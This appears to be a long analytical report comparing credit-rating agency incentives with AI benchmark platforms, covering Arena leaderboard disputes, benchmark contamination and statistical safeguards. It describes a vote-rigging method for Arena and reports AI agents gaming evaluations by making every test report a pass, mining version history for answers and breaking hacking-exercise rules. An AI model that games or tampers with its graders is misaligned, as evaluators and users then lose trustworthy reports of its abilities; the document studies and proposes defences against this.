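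In the model, the agency rates honestly only if a large enough fraction of its income comes from other sources. *Believe Only What You See* (Elamin, 2012) points out that this result assumes the agency also loses its other income if its reputation for rating complex products drops to zero. The agency then has a reason to be honest, because it would lose that income if investors caught it lying.

A rating agency that loses its reputation in one market may not lose its income from others. Elamin reports that Moody's income from complex securities fell sharply after the financial crisis, while its income from rating companies, financial institutions and public bodies dipped slightly and soon resumed its growth. This fits with what Cole and Cooley concede, that the agencies seemed to lose their reputation only for mortgage securities, and it weakens the case that having a broad business keeps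 an evaluator honest.

The same distinction applies to AI evaluators. Arena's paid evaluations draw on the same voters as its public ranking, so a scandal over the ranking would probably hurt sales of the evaluations. Developers can judge the quality of Scale AI's training data themselves and might keep buying it even if readers stopped using Scale's leaderboards. A large outside business like Scale's would soften the financial effect of a scandal and give an evaluator little extra reason to police gaming.

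Mathis and colleagues offer some evidence for their prediction. With other factors held constant, the proportion of subprime mortgage securities that the three main agencies rated AAA rose over eight years. The trend fits an agency that grows laxer as the business grows, but it would also fit an agency that became steadily more confident in a poor model.

### When a high rating has value of its own

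In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, Opp, Opp and Harris (2010) doubt that trusting investors explain much of the inflation in ratings. Many of the institutions that bought highly rated mortgage securities also created and sold them, so they had seen firsthand how the agencies worked. Investors could also see how many securities received the top grade. The paper compares this to a class where every student gets an A, so an employer will hardly take an A as a sign of quality.

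They point instead to the rating-based rules that Cole and Cooley also blame. Banks had to hold five times as much in reserve against a BBB+ security as against an AAA one. A bank would pay for an AAA label that reduced its required reserves, even if it knew the label was uninformative.

In Opp and colleagues' model, a rating agency chooses how carefully to test firms that want to borrow. Some firms are good and some are bad, and investors would lose money if they lent to all of them. When no rules depend on ratings, the agency reports its test results truthfully even though the firms pay it. Each bad firm given a top rating would make the rating less convincing, and the agency would lose more from lower fees than it gained from the extra sales. On this point, Opp and colleagues agree with those who defend payment by the rated party.

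Now suppose that a regulated investor gains a benefit y from holding a security just because it has the top rating. The agency can raise its fee to capture that benefit. Let g and b be the shares of good and bad firms, m the probability that the test misjudges a firm, and C the cost of testing. A good firm with a top rating adds v_G to the agency's revenue before the benefit, and a bad one adds v_B, which is negative. The agency does better by giving every firm the top rating, untested, if

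mg(v_G + y) + C > −(1 − m)b(v_B + y)

The left side is what the agency gains by not testing. It collects from good firms that the test would have rejected by mistake, and it saves the cost of the test. The right side is the harm the additional bad firms do to the rating's value. As y rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks.

Opp and colleagues illustrate the effect with an example in which 70% of firms are good, v_G is 0.10 and v_B is −0.35 for each unit invested. Under their formulas, the agency stops testing altogether once the benefit y reaches about 0.09. Just below that point, it still tests seriously and misjudges about 24% of firms. If testing is twice as expensive, it stops at a benefit of about 0.06. Testing also stops at a lower benefit for products that are hard to evaluate, which would help to explain why about 60% of collateralised debt obligations were rated AAA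 when only about 1% of corporate bonds were.

Reputation cannot correct this, because the agency deceives nobody. Its customers know that the rating is uninformative and still want it. Only the regulator, whose rule created the demand, can object.

Opp and colleagues suggest that the argument extends to other settings where a third party relies mechanically on a report. For AI models, the third party could be a purchasing department that considers only the ten highest-ranked models, or an investor who releases money when a developer reaches first place. A developer would then value the rank for the access to buyers or funding it brings, and some readers would not want it corrected. It is unclear how far AI scores already work this way. The effect would be stronger if a government or large company wrote a ranking into its purchasing rules.

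### From false ratings to tolerated gaming

All three models concern an agency that issues a false or empty rating. An AI platform more often has to decide whether to permit or overlook gaming by the developers it scores. The condition that follows adapts the models' logic to that decision and is not a result from the literature.

A platform gains from tolerance in two ways. It keeps the profit, K, that it would lose if strict rules drove customers away, and it saves S, the cost of policing. Against this, outsiders may expose the gaming and hold the platform responsible. Let x be the chance of that happening in a year, and L the value of the business the platform would then lose. Tolerance pays if

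K + S > x × L

K is a net figure, because a strict platform may lose one developer's business but gain that of rivals whom the gaming had pushed down the ranking. K is then small or even negative. Trusting readers affect both sides of the comparison, because a developer gains more from a high rank when readers believe it, and the platform loses less on exposure if they pay no attention to the news. Bansal and Maini saw people celebrating leads too small to mean much, which is some sign that AI has such readers.

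A hypothetical platform has a large customer that relies on a permitted form of gaming. Banning the practice would lose the platform $3 million a year in profit from that customer, and enforcing the ban would cost another $1 million a year. If the platform allows the practice, it has a 10% chance each year of being exposed, which would cost it $30 million. For simplicity, this example treats policing as always effective and free of any risk of scandal.

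| Change from the starting case | Gain from tolerance, K + S ($m) | Expected loss, x × L ($m) | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 1 = 4 | 10% × 30 = 3 | Tolerate |
| Chance of exposure rises to 15% | 4 | 15% × 30 = 4.5 | Police |
| Loss on exposure rises to $45m | 4 | 10% × 45 = 4.5 | Police |
| Other developers would bring a strict platform $1.5m more profit | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | 3 | Police |
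| Policing costs nothing | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Profit from the large customer doubles | 6 + 1 = 7 | 3 | Tolerate |

In the starting case, the platform would switch to policing once the chance of exposure passes 13.3% or the resulting loss passes $40 million. Even if policing were free, the platform would only be indifferent, because the customer's business is worth more to it than the checks cost. On these numbers, a donor who paid for better detection tools would change little unless the tools also helped outsiders find the gaming.

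If a platform that tolerates gaming has a 10% chance of being exposed each year, its chance of being exposed within five years is 41%. That may be a reason to stop early, but past tolerance makes stopping harder, because a new check may show that the platform's own old rankings were wrong. The platform then has to publish an embarrassing correction or keep the finding quiet.

Both x and L are probably lower for tolerance than for an outright false score, because a platform can publicly defend a practice it permits or promise to tighten the rules. In Bolton and colleagues' model, the fee has to outweigh the loss of all future business, while a tolerant platform may face only a temporary setback.

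If this account is right, platforms should be most lenient with their largest customers and when checks are expensive. They should tighten their rules mainly after outsiders find a problem. If Mathis and colleagues are right, leniency should also grow with a platform's standing, which is the opposite of what the reputation view predicts.

### Where AI scores differ from bond ratings

A platform that tolerates inflated scores should be much more likely to be exposed than a rating agency that inflates bond ratings. Anyone who can use a released AI model can run it on different tests within days, whereas it may take years to find out whether a bond's rating was sound.

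Elamin's own model suggests that this difference matters. He argues that agencies rated ordinary bonds decently but failed on complex securities mainly because outsiders could check a bond rating against a company's public accounts. In his model, an agency whose ratings nobody can check will not always report truthfully, however much it cares about the future. If there is any fixed chance each period that someone will verify a rating, a sufficiently patient agency can stay completely honest. An agency that is too impatient will lie even when verification is certain.

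However, retesting cannot always show whether a score was gamed. A model that ranks first on Arena and fifth on another test may have been gamed, or the two tests may measure different things. Outsiders cannot easily repeat a ranking based on millions of votes, and they cannot test variants that a developer tested privately and never released. Much like the issuer described by Bolton and colleagues, that developer can see a score first and keep a poor one from the public.

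When a bond defaults, its holders lose money on a known date and have a reason to ask who vouched for it. A company that buys an overrated AI model, however, gets somewhat worse answers than it could have had and may never find out. So although AI scores are easier to check than bond ratings, fewer readers have a pressing reason to check them, and the share who trust the scores may stay high for a long time.

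Arena is also paid differently from the agency in Bolton and colleagues' model, which earns its fee only if the issuer likes the rating. Labs pay Arena for analysis, not for a place on the leaderboard, so its income does not depend directly on high scores. This may leave K close to zero.

Platforms could still have an indirect incentive to tolerate inflated scores. Bolton and colleagues concede that even if issuers had to pay before seeing their rating, repeated dealings could restore the pressure to inflate ratings, since an issuer can take its next job elsewhere. Arena's customers could also take their business elsewhere. A developer might want strict measurement in the private Arena evaluation that guides its engineers, but lenient rules for the public ranking that it quotes in its advertising.

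## The view that detection, not motive, is the obstacle

A third view is that a platform usually can't tell when a developer games its scores. The first two views assume that it can, and that it then chooses whether to act. An inflated score looks much like an accurate one, and a fixed test becomes less useful as developers tailor their models to it, so even an evaluator that cared only about accuracy would publish some gamed results. If this view is right, changing who pays the evaluator will achieve less than improving its measurements.

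### Rigged votes

Arena discards votes from conversations that mention a model's name, so an attacker gains nothing by asking the models who they are. Huang, Nasr, Angelopoulos (who now runs Arena) and colleagues describe a way round this filter in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). The attacker sends a prompt to many models in advance, collects their answers and trains a simple classifier on the words each model tends to use. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier recognised most target models more than 95% of the time. The attacker then uses the same prompts on the site, votes for the target whenever it appears, and otherwise abstains.

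The researchers simulated this attack on 1.7 million past votes. 381 rigged votes lifted the model in 129th place by four places, and 3,127 lifted the fifth-placed model to first. The attacker can't choose which models appear, so casting those 3,127 votes would take about 206,000 conversations.

On a site with no defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifier. Arena has always had some defences, such as bot detection. If a site also ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new prompt and a new classifier for each conversation. At about $2.20 each, 206,000 conversations would cost roughly $450,000.

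A model's own developer could avoid most of that expense by logging every answer the model gives and looking for a match, or by training the model to leave a hidden mark in its text. The defence is therefore weakest against developers, who gain most from a high rank.

A site can also look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. This catches an attacker who votes at random when the target model is absent, but not one who copies the public ranking. Publishing a slightly scrambled ranking would expose the copier but also mislead honest readers. An attacker with enough money could hire real people to vote. Huang and colleagues conclude that defences can raise the cost of an attack but can't rule one out.

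Arena told the researchers that it knew of no attempt to rig its leaderboard. This is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a careful attack would look like ordinary voting. If Arena missed any rigging, a lack of motive to catch it is a poor explanation. Arena earns nothing from rigged votes, and after the researchers reported the weakness in August 2024, it worked with them on defences and began adding a login and more bot checks.

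### Test answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI coding. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, writes a change, and succeeds if the change passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three software engineers had checked each of 1,699 candidate problems.

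In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. It cited faulty tests and contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

At least six engineers checked the tests for each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Many tests required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as the name of a particular function. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

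To check for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different developers about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Contamination also helps a model pass the faulty tests, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the function name the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included information from a later version's release notes, which named a parameter that the tests required.

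None of this requires deliberate cheating, because the problems come from public code that many developers use for training anyway. A developer can also train on new problems that closely resemble the test, which leaves no copied text to find. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) describe both practices and consider widespread intentional misconduct hard, if not impossible, to prove.

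OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, a set of longer tasks on which it had found much less contamination. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, after a second audit, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests too lax to catch an incomplete fix, while others demanded details that a model could only guess or remember. If that estimate is right, a model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI named no successor and called for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models.

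OpenAI has a stake in tests that rank its own models, and its first audit looked only at problems that its model tended to fail. But it also uses such scores to decide whether a model is safe to release, so it has good reason to want accurate ones. It had money, skilled staff and a strong motive, and it still endorsed two benchmarks before finding out how faulty they were.

Tests also become less reliable for reasons unrelated to training. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. Before release, its makers had people and AI models check the tasks and try to exploit them. Within months, users had filed more than 50 defect reports. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that 28 tasks needed repair. In 43% of those, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website.

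The repairs raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points and moved agents by up to three places in the ranking, although the overall order changed little. A longer time limit closed a 20-point gap between two ways of connecting GPT-5.4 to its tools. A sudden rise in a score can therefore have many innocent causes, which makes gaming harder to detect.

### Agents that exploit the grader

An agent can often reach the files and software that decide its score. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to score 100% on SWE-bench Verified by inserting code that made every test report a pass. Ordinary models find shortcuts too. The same paper cites an audit in which a Claude Opus model got a sizeable share of its passes on SWE-bench Pro by finding the answer in a project's version history. According to The Decoder's *Every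 frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the British government's testers gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises with clear rules, and all five tried to get round the rules.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard of proof for gaming. An auditor must show that the test left a shortcut open, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it has not inflated its score. The paper's tool, HackDetect, has a language model look for evidence of all three in the record of a run, then checks the evidence the model cites against the original files.

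The researchers applied the tool to 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. They found evidence of shortcuts in 67.0% of runs on Frontier Science and 66.7% of tasks on AutoLab. One AutoLab task required an efficient sorting method that used at most 60 comparisons, and the agent earned full marks by submitting a published design without searching for one itself. Where the researchers could compare a score with what the agent would have earned without the shortcut, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00, with 1 as full marks. Those differences come from runs with a known shortcut, so they are weak evidence about the average score.

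NIST, the US standards agency, reports much lower rates from a review of evaluation logs by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On SWE-bench Verified, the rate was 0.1% for looking up solutions and 0.2% for tampering with the grader. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, a hacking test, the rate was 4.8%, because agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

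The definitions explain part of the difference. Shao and colleagues count an ordinary web search as gaming if it replaces the ability the test is meant to measure, even when the rules allow searching. The rest of the difference probably depends on what an agent can access during each test, which the evaluator can control.

CAISI warns that checking every record by hand for cheating can take too long and that spot checks may miss rare cases. It recommends AI tools that search the records for suspicious behaviour.

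### Holdouts and fresh questions

Keeping test questions secret is the obvious remedy for contamination, but it depends on the arrangements for protecting them. To test a model that runs on its developer's own servers, an evaluator has to send the questions there. Secrecy can be harder to ensure when a developer also funds the benchmark. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, agreed only verbally not to train on its problems.

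Another approach is to keep adding new questions, as the benchmarks LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do. This limits how many answers a model can have memorised. But someone has to write and check each new batch, and the new questions can still have faults. Scores from different months also come from different questions, so readers can't compare them directly.

A secret test may also measure something slightly different from the public test it replaces. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores the consequences of this mismatch in a simulated market. Six developers compete for 51 groups of users over 40 monthly rounds, and the simulation also includes an evaluator, a regulator, funders and the media. The main strategic decisions are made by language models in one version and by fixed rules in another.

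Each developer's AI model has an ability level in each of six areas, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities, plus random error. User satisfaction is also a weighted average, but its weights reflect what the users need. The study tracks the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs it matches best. Making a benchmark private changes its weights somewhat, to represent the difference between familiar and unseen questions.

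When the evaluator made all 13 benchmarks private, the gap narrowed on 10 and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened on the same three in all ten runs with language models making the decisions. With fixed rules instead of language models, the gap narrowed on nine.

Clinical reasoning tests show how this happens. The public test mostly rewards knowledge, but the developers' models are stronger at reasoning because the benchmarks as a group reward it more. The private version happens to give reasoning more weight. If a model scores 80 for reasoning and 50 for knowledge, it gets 60.5 on a public test weighted 65% for knowledge and 35% for reasoning. On a private version weighted 55% for knowledge and 45% for reasoning, it gets 63.5, although it is no more useful to a doctor.

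Dave and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis, and much of it follows from how they built the simulation. They set the benchmark weights by hand. When they included a test of specialist knowledge from the start, the clinical and legal gaps no longer widened in the runs with fixed rules. When the private tests kept the public weights, no benchmark's gap consistently widened or narrowed. The study doesn't establish how often real private tests give misleading results, but it gives an evaluator a reason to check what its private tests measure as well as whether they have leaked.

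### How many false votes a lead can survive

An evaluator that can't find every false vote can still calculate how many it would take to overturn a result. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) attaches a number, k, to each comparison between two models. The platform can then state that model A leads model B unless someone corrupted more than k of the votes between them. This statement has a small probability of being wrong, α, which the platform sets in advance at a level such as 5%. The statement does not mean that anyone corrupted a vote, or that the number of corrupted votes is below k.

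In the calculation, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on A in every vote. With a bet of size λ, a win for A multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ/2, a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ/2, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If A is no better than B and all votes are genuine, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the evidence for A is therefore convincing only if the gambler has more than 20 units.

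A forged vote can multiply the money by at most 1 + λ/2. If the gambler now has K units, k is the number of forged votes it would take to get from 1/α to K:

k = ln(αK) / ln(1 + λ/2), rounded down

Suppose A wins 600 of 1,000 votes and λ is 0.2. Each win multiplies the money by 1.1 and each loss by 0.9, so K is 1.1^600 × 0.9^400, or about 3.4 million. The formula gives a k of 126.

Altering a genuine vote does more damage than adding a forged one. Changing a loss into a win removes a factor of 0.9 and adds a factor of 1.1, so the divisor becomes ln(1.1/0.9) and k falls to 60. Both guarantees hold at every moment, even if the attacker watches the published numbers and casts all the false votes at once.

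Strictly, this formula certifies that A has had an advantage at some point in the voting. If both models stay the same, this means A is ahead. For models that change, Khosravi and Huo give a similar formula for an average lead. They also run 14 bets of different sizes together, because the best size depends on how far apart the models are.

Close leads get no guarantee. A model with a 20-point lead on Arena's scale should win about 529 of 1,000 votes against its rival. With that result, the gambler's money reaches at most 5.4 units, whatever the size of the bet, which is too little for a guarantee even if nobody corrupted a vote.

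On 1.8 million real Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, the rankings of clearly separated pairs of models could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, or half as many altered ones. The ranking of the closest of the four pairs examined could withstand about 200. When the researchers certified all pairs at once, they could not place GPT-4o above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also replayed attacks that promoted the slightly worse model in a pair. With 100 forged votes, a standard confidence interval supported the wrong order 40% of the time, and with 400 it always did. The new method did so about 1% of the time.

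Results were worse on fixed benchmarks. On five of them, including SWE-bench Verified, the method could not certify that the first-placed model was better than the second when all pairs were compared together. No claim about the top five models held if more than seven questions were contaminated. By comparison, GPT-5.2 solved 31 supposedly near-impossible problems on SWE-bench Verified.

Readers still have to judge whether an attacker could have exceeded k, and the guarantee covers only false or altered records. If a developer enters a special version of its model, every vote for that version may be genuine, and readers cannot detect this from k.

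### Detection is also a choice

A platform decides how much effort to put into detection. OpenAI's second audit had five engineers review each of 286 suspect tasks, or 1,430 reviews. Work on that scale is expensive for a university group, but a company with Arena's income can afford it. AI tools are making such work cheaper, though they still need supervision. The tool that Buchanan and colleagues used on Terminal-Bench flagged 71% of the tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, and 57% of its flags were correct.

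When gaming is harder to detect, a platform also has less reason to look for it. Even a platform with no customer to please saves money by not policing. In the earlier example, the risk of exposure made policing worth at most $3 million a year. If the gaming is hidden well enough to cut the yearly chance of exposure from 10% to 5%, that maximum falls to $1.5 million. So a profit-seeking platform may do least about the gaming that is hardest to find, even if no developer has asked it to ignore the problem.

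Some precautions don't require the platform to catch anyone. It can remove a project's version history before a test, cut off internet access, or keep the grading code out of an agent's reach. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". A leaderboard would publish its checks for leaked answers and, where a cleaner set of questions exists, a second score on that set. Difficulty of detection is a poor excuse for not fixing a weakness that is public and has a known remedy.

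A platform does not need to detect practices that it permits. Arena runs developers' private tests itself, so it can count the variants each developer has tried.

| Form of gaming | What a willing platform can see | How much the detection view explains |
|---|---|---|
| Rigged votes | Clumsy attacks, but not hired voters or a developer that recognises its own model | Most of it |
| Training on test items | Memorised text, if it questions the model, but not training on close imitations | Most of it |
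| New ways to exploit a grader | Little until someone examines the records | Much of it, at first |
| Known ways to exploit a grader | The open shortcut | Little |
| Permitted practices, such as private testing | The practice itself | None |

If detection is the main obstacle, a platform should fix a weakness soon after someone demonstrates it, even when a large customer benefits from it. Arena's response to the vote-rigging research fits this prediction, but no customer could openly object to stricter checks on voters. Restricting a practice that paying developers openly rely on would be a harder test of the platform's motives.

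## Chatbot Arena: did readers punish the platform for gamed scores?

Strausz's account differs from that of Bolton and colleagues on how readers react when a score turns out to be too high. Strausz's certifier stays honest because buyers abandon it after one false report. In Bolton and colleagues' account, enough investors take ratings at face value that an agency can profit from inflating them.

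Arena, then called LMArena, faced two controversies over its leaderboard in April 2025. Early in the month, users found that Meta had won a high rank with a model it had not released. At the end of the month, a group of researchers accused Arena of running the leaderboard by rules that favoured a few large developers.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on the first weekend of April. The launch announcement, reproduced by Willison, advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. It also made a version of Maverick the highest-ranked open-source model, which Huang and Palazzolo's *Llama 4's Rocky Debut* gives as one reason the release looked good at first glance.

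People who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one ranked on Chatbot Arena. Meta had labelled the ranked version experimental, but many users assumed it was the public one. They soon noticed that the public version did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers seen in the Arena battles.

Arena responded on 8 April. It released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review, added the downloadable Maverick to the site and promised to update its rules. In a statement that Willison quotes, Arena blamed Meta, saying Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

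The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that by 12 April the public version of Maverick ranked 32nd. The 30-place drop from second place exaggerates the difference, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which draws on an index of many benchmarks, ranks the public version 15th of the 101 models it was tracking at the time. So the public version was a respectable model, but both rankings put it well below second place.

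Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said on a podcast quoted by Willison that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick for the top of Arena, and that the released version had no such tuning. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* adds that, by LeCun's account, Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved.

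These admissions concern Meta and do not show that Arena knew which version Meta would release, or that it wanted to help Meta. But Arena's own rules should have prevented the problem. In its March 2024 policy, LMSYS (2024) limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could download or use through a public service. An unreleased chat version did not qualify. Arena may have relaxed the rule by 2025, failed to apply it or relied on Meta's word. The mismatch was not hard to detect, since ordinary users spotted it within days by reading the answers.

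### The charges in *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Three weeks after Arena's statement, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) extended the criticism from one model to Arena's treatment of developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and stood to gain from different rules. They began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its proprietary rivals. When they asked Arena about this in November 2024, they learned that some developers were testing several variants in private. They disclose this history in the paper.

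The study covers about two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Arena had released much of this data, but without the private tests. To find these tests, the researchers ran a script on the site from January to March 2025 and collected 5,864 more battles. The script asked both models in each battle who had trained them. Arena discards votes from such conversations, so the script did not affect the ranking.

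Based on the models' answers, the researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs. Some of the attributions may be mistaken, because a model can be wrong about its maker. The three months also coincided with Meta's preparations for Llama 4, so a different developer might have come first in another period.

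Singh and colleagues say Arena had an undisclosed policy of letting developers test many variants privately. A developer could test as many as Arena allowed, see the scores and publish only the best variant. They also point to rapid changes at the top of the ranking. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a newer Google model regained the lead the next day. They doubt that one developer could reach the top twice in a week without testing several versions in parallel. The timing suggests parallel testing, but there could be other explanations.

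### Who received the data

Private tests also give a developer information, because a developer that runs its own model can keep every request the model receives in battles. Singh and colleagues estimate the shares as follows:

| Recipient | Share of Arena's data |
|---|---|
| All proprietary developers | 61.4% |
| OpenAI alone | 20.4% |
| Google alone | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
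| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.9% |

Arena chose some models for battles far more often than others, which caused part of the imbalance. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the battles the researchers collected. The highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Each daily sample contained only 100 to 200 battles, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but sampling error alone can't explain a tenfold gap.

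Arena also stopped using many older models. By March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models hardly appeared in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This was true of nearly 90% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones.

Removing a model can distort the scores of those that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one type and only 20% of the time on the other. If the site removed D before the second type became common, B's score included its early wins over D but no matches against D on the second type. As a result, B and C ranked too high, and A and D too low. The mix of requests on Arena has shifted in a similar way, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

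To find out whether Arena data helps a developer score well, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the proportion of Arena conversations in the training data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
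|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the score on MMLU's general-knowledge questions fell slightly. The models had become better at the kind of request Arena users make but showed no sign of wider improvement. Some of the gain may come from repetition, since 7.3% of requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

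### Testing the rules with Cohere's own models

The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they submitted private variants of their own. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

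The 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise. Arena's margins of about 20 points either way imply a typical error of about 11 points in each score, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is harder to explain by chance and probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them.

In one paper's simulation of a developer testing 20 variants of differing strength, the best score was about 50 points above the average. The paper's summary box instead gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and The Decoder repeated that figure. The detailed account of the simulation supports only the 50-point figure.

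Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant a developer tests, cap the number of private variants (they suggest three at a time), retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, choose the battles that reduce uncertainty fastest, and list every model it removes.

### Arena's reply

LMArena thanked the researchers and accepted some of their recommendations, but it also listed what it considered factual errors. Some of its objections are much stronger than others.

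LMArena objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of the gap arises because the paper's figure covers only fully open-source models, while LMArena's includes open-weight models such as Llama. The paper's figures for fully open-source and open-weight models add up to 38.6%. The comparison with 40.9% is still rough, because LMArena described its figure in an anniversary post as the share of battles that involve an open model, and every battle has two models.

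**The gain from private tests.** LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed, an assumption unrelated to real results on the site. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. It argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

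LMArena replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies' scores overlapped, so the experiment gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one and benefit from the noise.

LMArena answered the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Singh and colleagues had already said that Cohere's private variants in this period were part of their experiment, and that the company had never submitted any before. Equal access also does little to help a developer that doesn't know about it.

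LMArena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. LMSYS did publish rules then for anonymous tests with private results, and a developer could withdraw a model partway through. But the rules did not mention testing several variants of the same model. LMArena effectively conceded this when it promised to state in future that every developer may test multiple variants.

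LMArena objected that the 112% gain does not apply to live votes because it was measured on ArenaHard, a fixed test with a language model as judge. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's, but a match across many models does not guarantee that training on Arena data would raise a live score by as much. Later evidence does support their claim that such training raises scores. In October 2026, Arena's own researchers showed that training on Arena votes could lift an image model to second place on a live leaderboard.

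LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. That would explain some of the unequal sampling even if LMArena had no wish to favour particular companies, although the companies with the best models still received more data.

### Luck and merit in the best of 27

Much of the dispute over private testing comes from confusing two effects. A developer that tests many variants may publish a score that is high by chance, or it may find a variant that voters actually prefer.

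Luck depends on the number of votes. The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* derives the typical error, or standard deviation, of a score after n votes between evenly matched models:

σ_noise = 347.4 / √n

With 3,000 votes, the typical error in a score is 6.3 points. If a developer tests N identical variants and keeps the highest score, that score will tend to be too high. Singh and colleagues estimate the excess by multiplying the typical error by √(2 ln N). For 27 variants the multiplier is 2.6, which gives about 16 points, but the formula is an upper limit that is accurate only when N is very large. The expected maximum of 27 random draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.0, so the highest score is about 13 points too high on average.

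For 50 identical variants, their formula gives 17.7 points, and the exact multiplier of 2.25 gives about 14. LMArena's estimate was 11, so the two sides were not far apart on how much luck alone could raise a score. A 13-point error makes a model appear to win 51.9% of its battles against an equal. That matters only in a close race, though people have celebrated smaller leads. Luck matters more when there are fewer votes. With 1,000 votes per variant, the minimum in Arena's current rules, the best of 27 variants would score 22 points too high.

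Real variants also differ in strength. If σ_true is the standard deviation of their true scores, the measured scores have a standard deviation of

σ_total = √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

and the best of 27 will lie about 2.0 × σ_total above the average variant. The real part of that lead is the fraction σ_true² / σ_total², assuming that both the differences and the errors follow a normal distribution. With 3,000 votes for each variant, the split is:

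| Standard deviation of true scores (points) | Expected lead of the best variant (points) | Real advantage (points) | Luck (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

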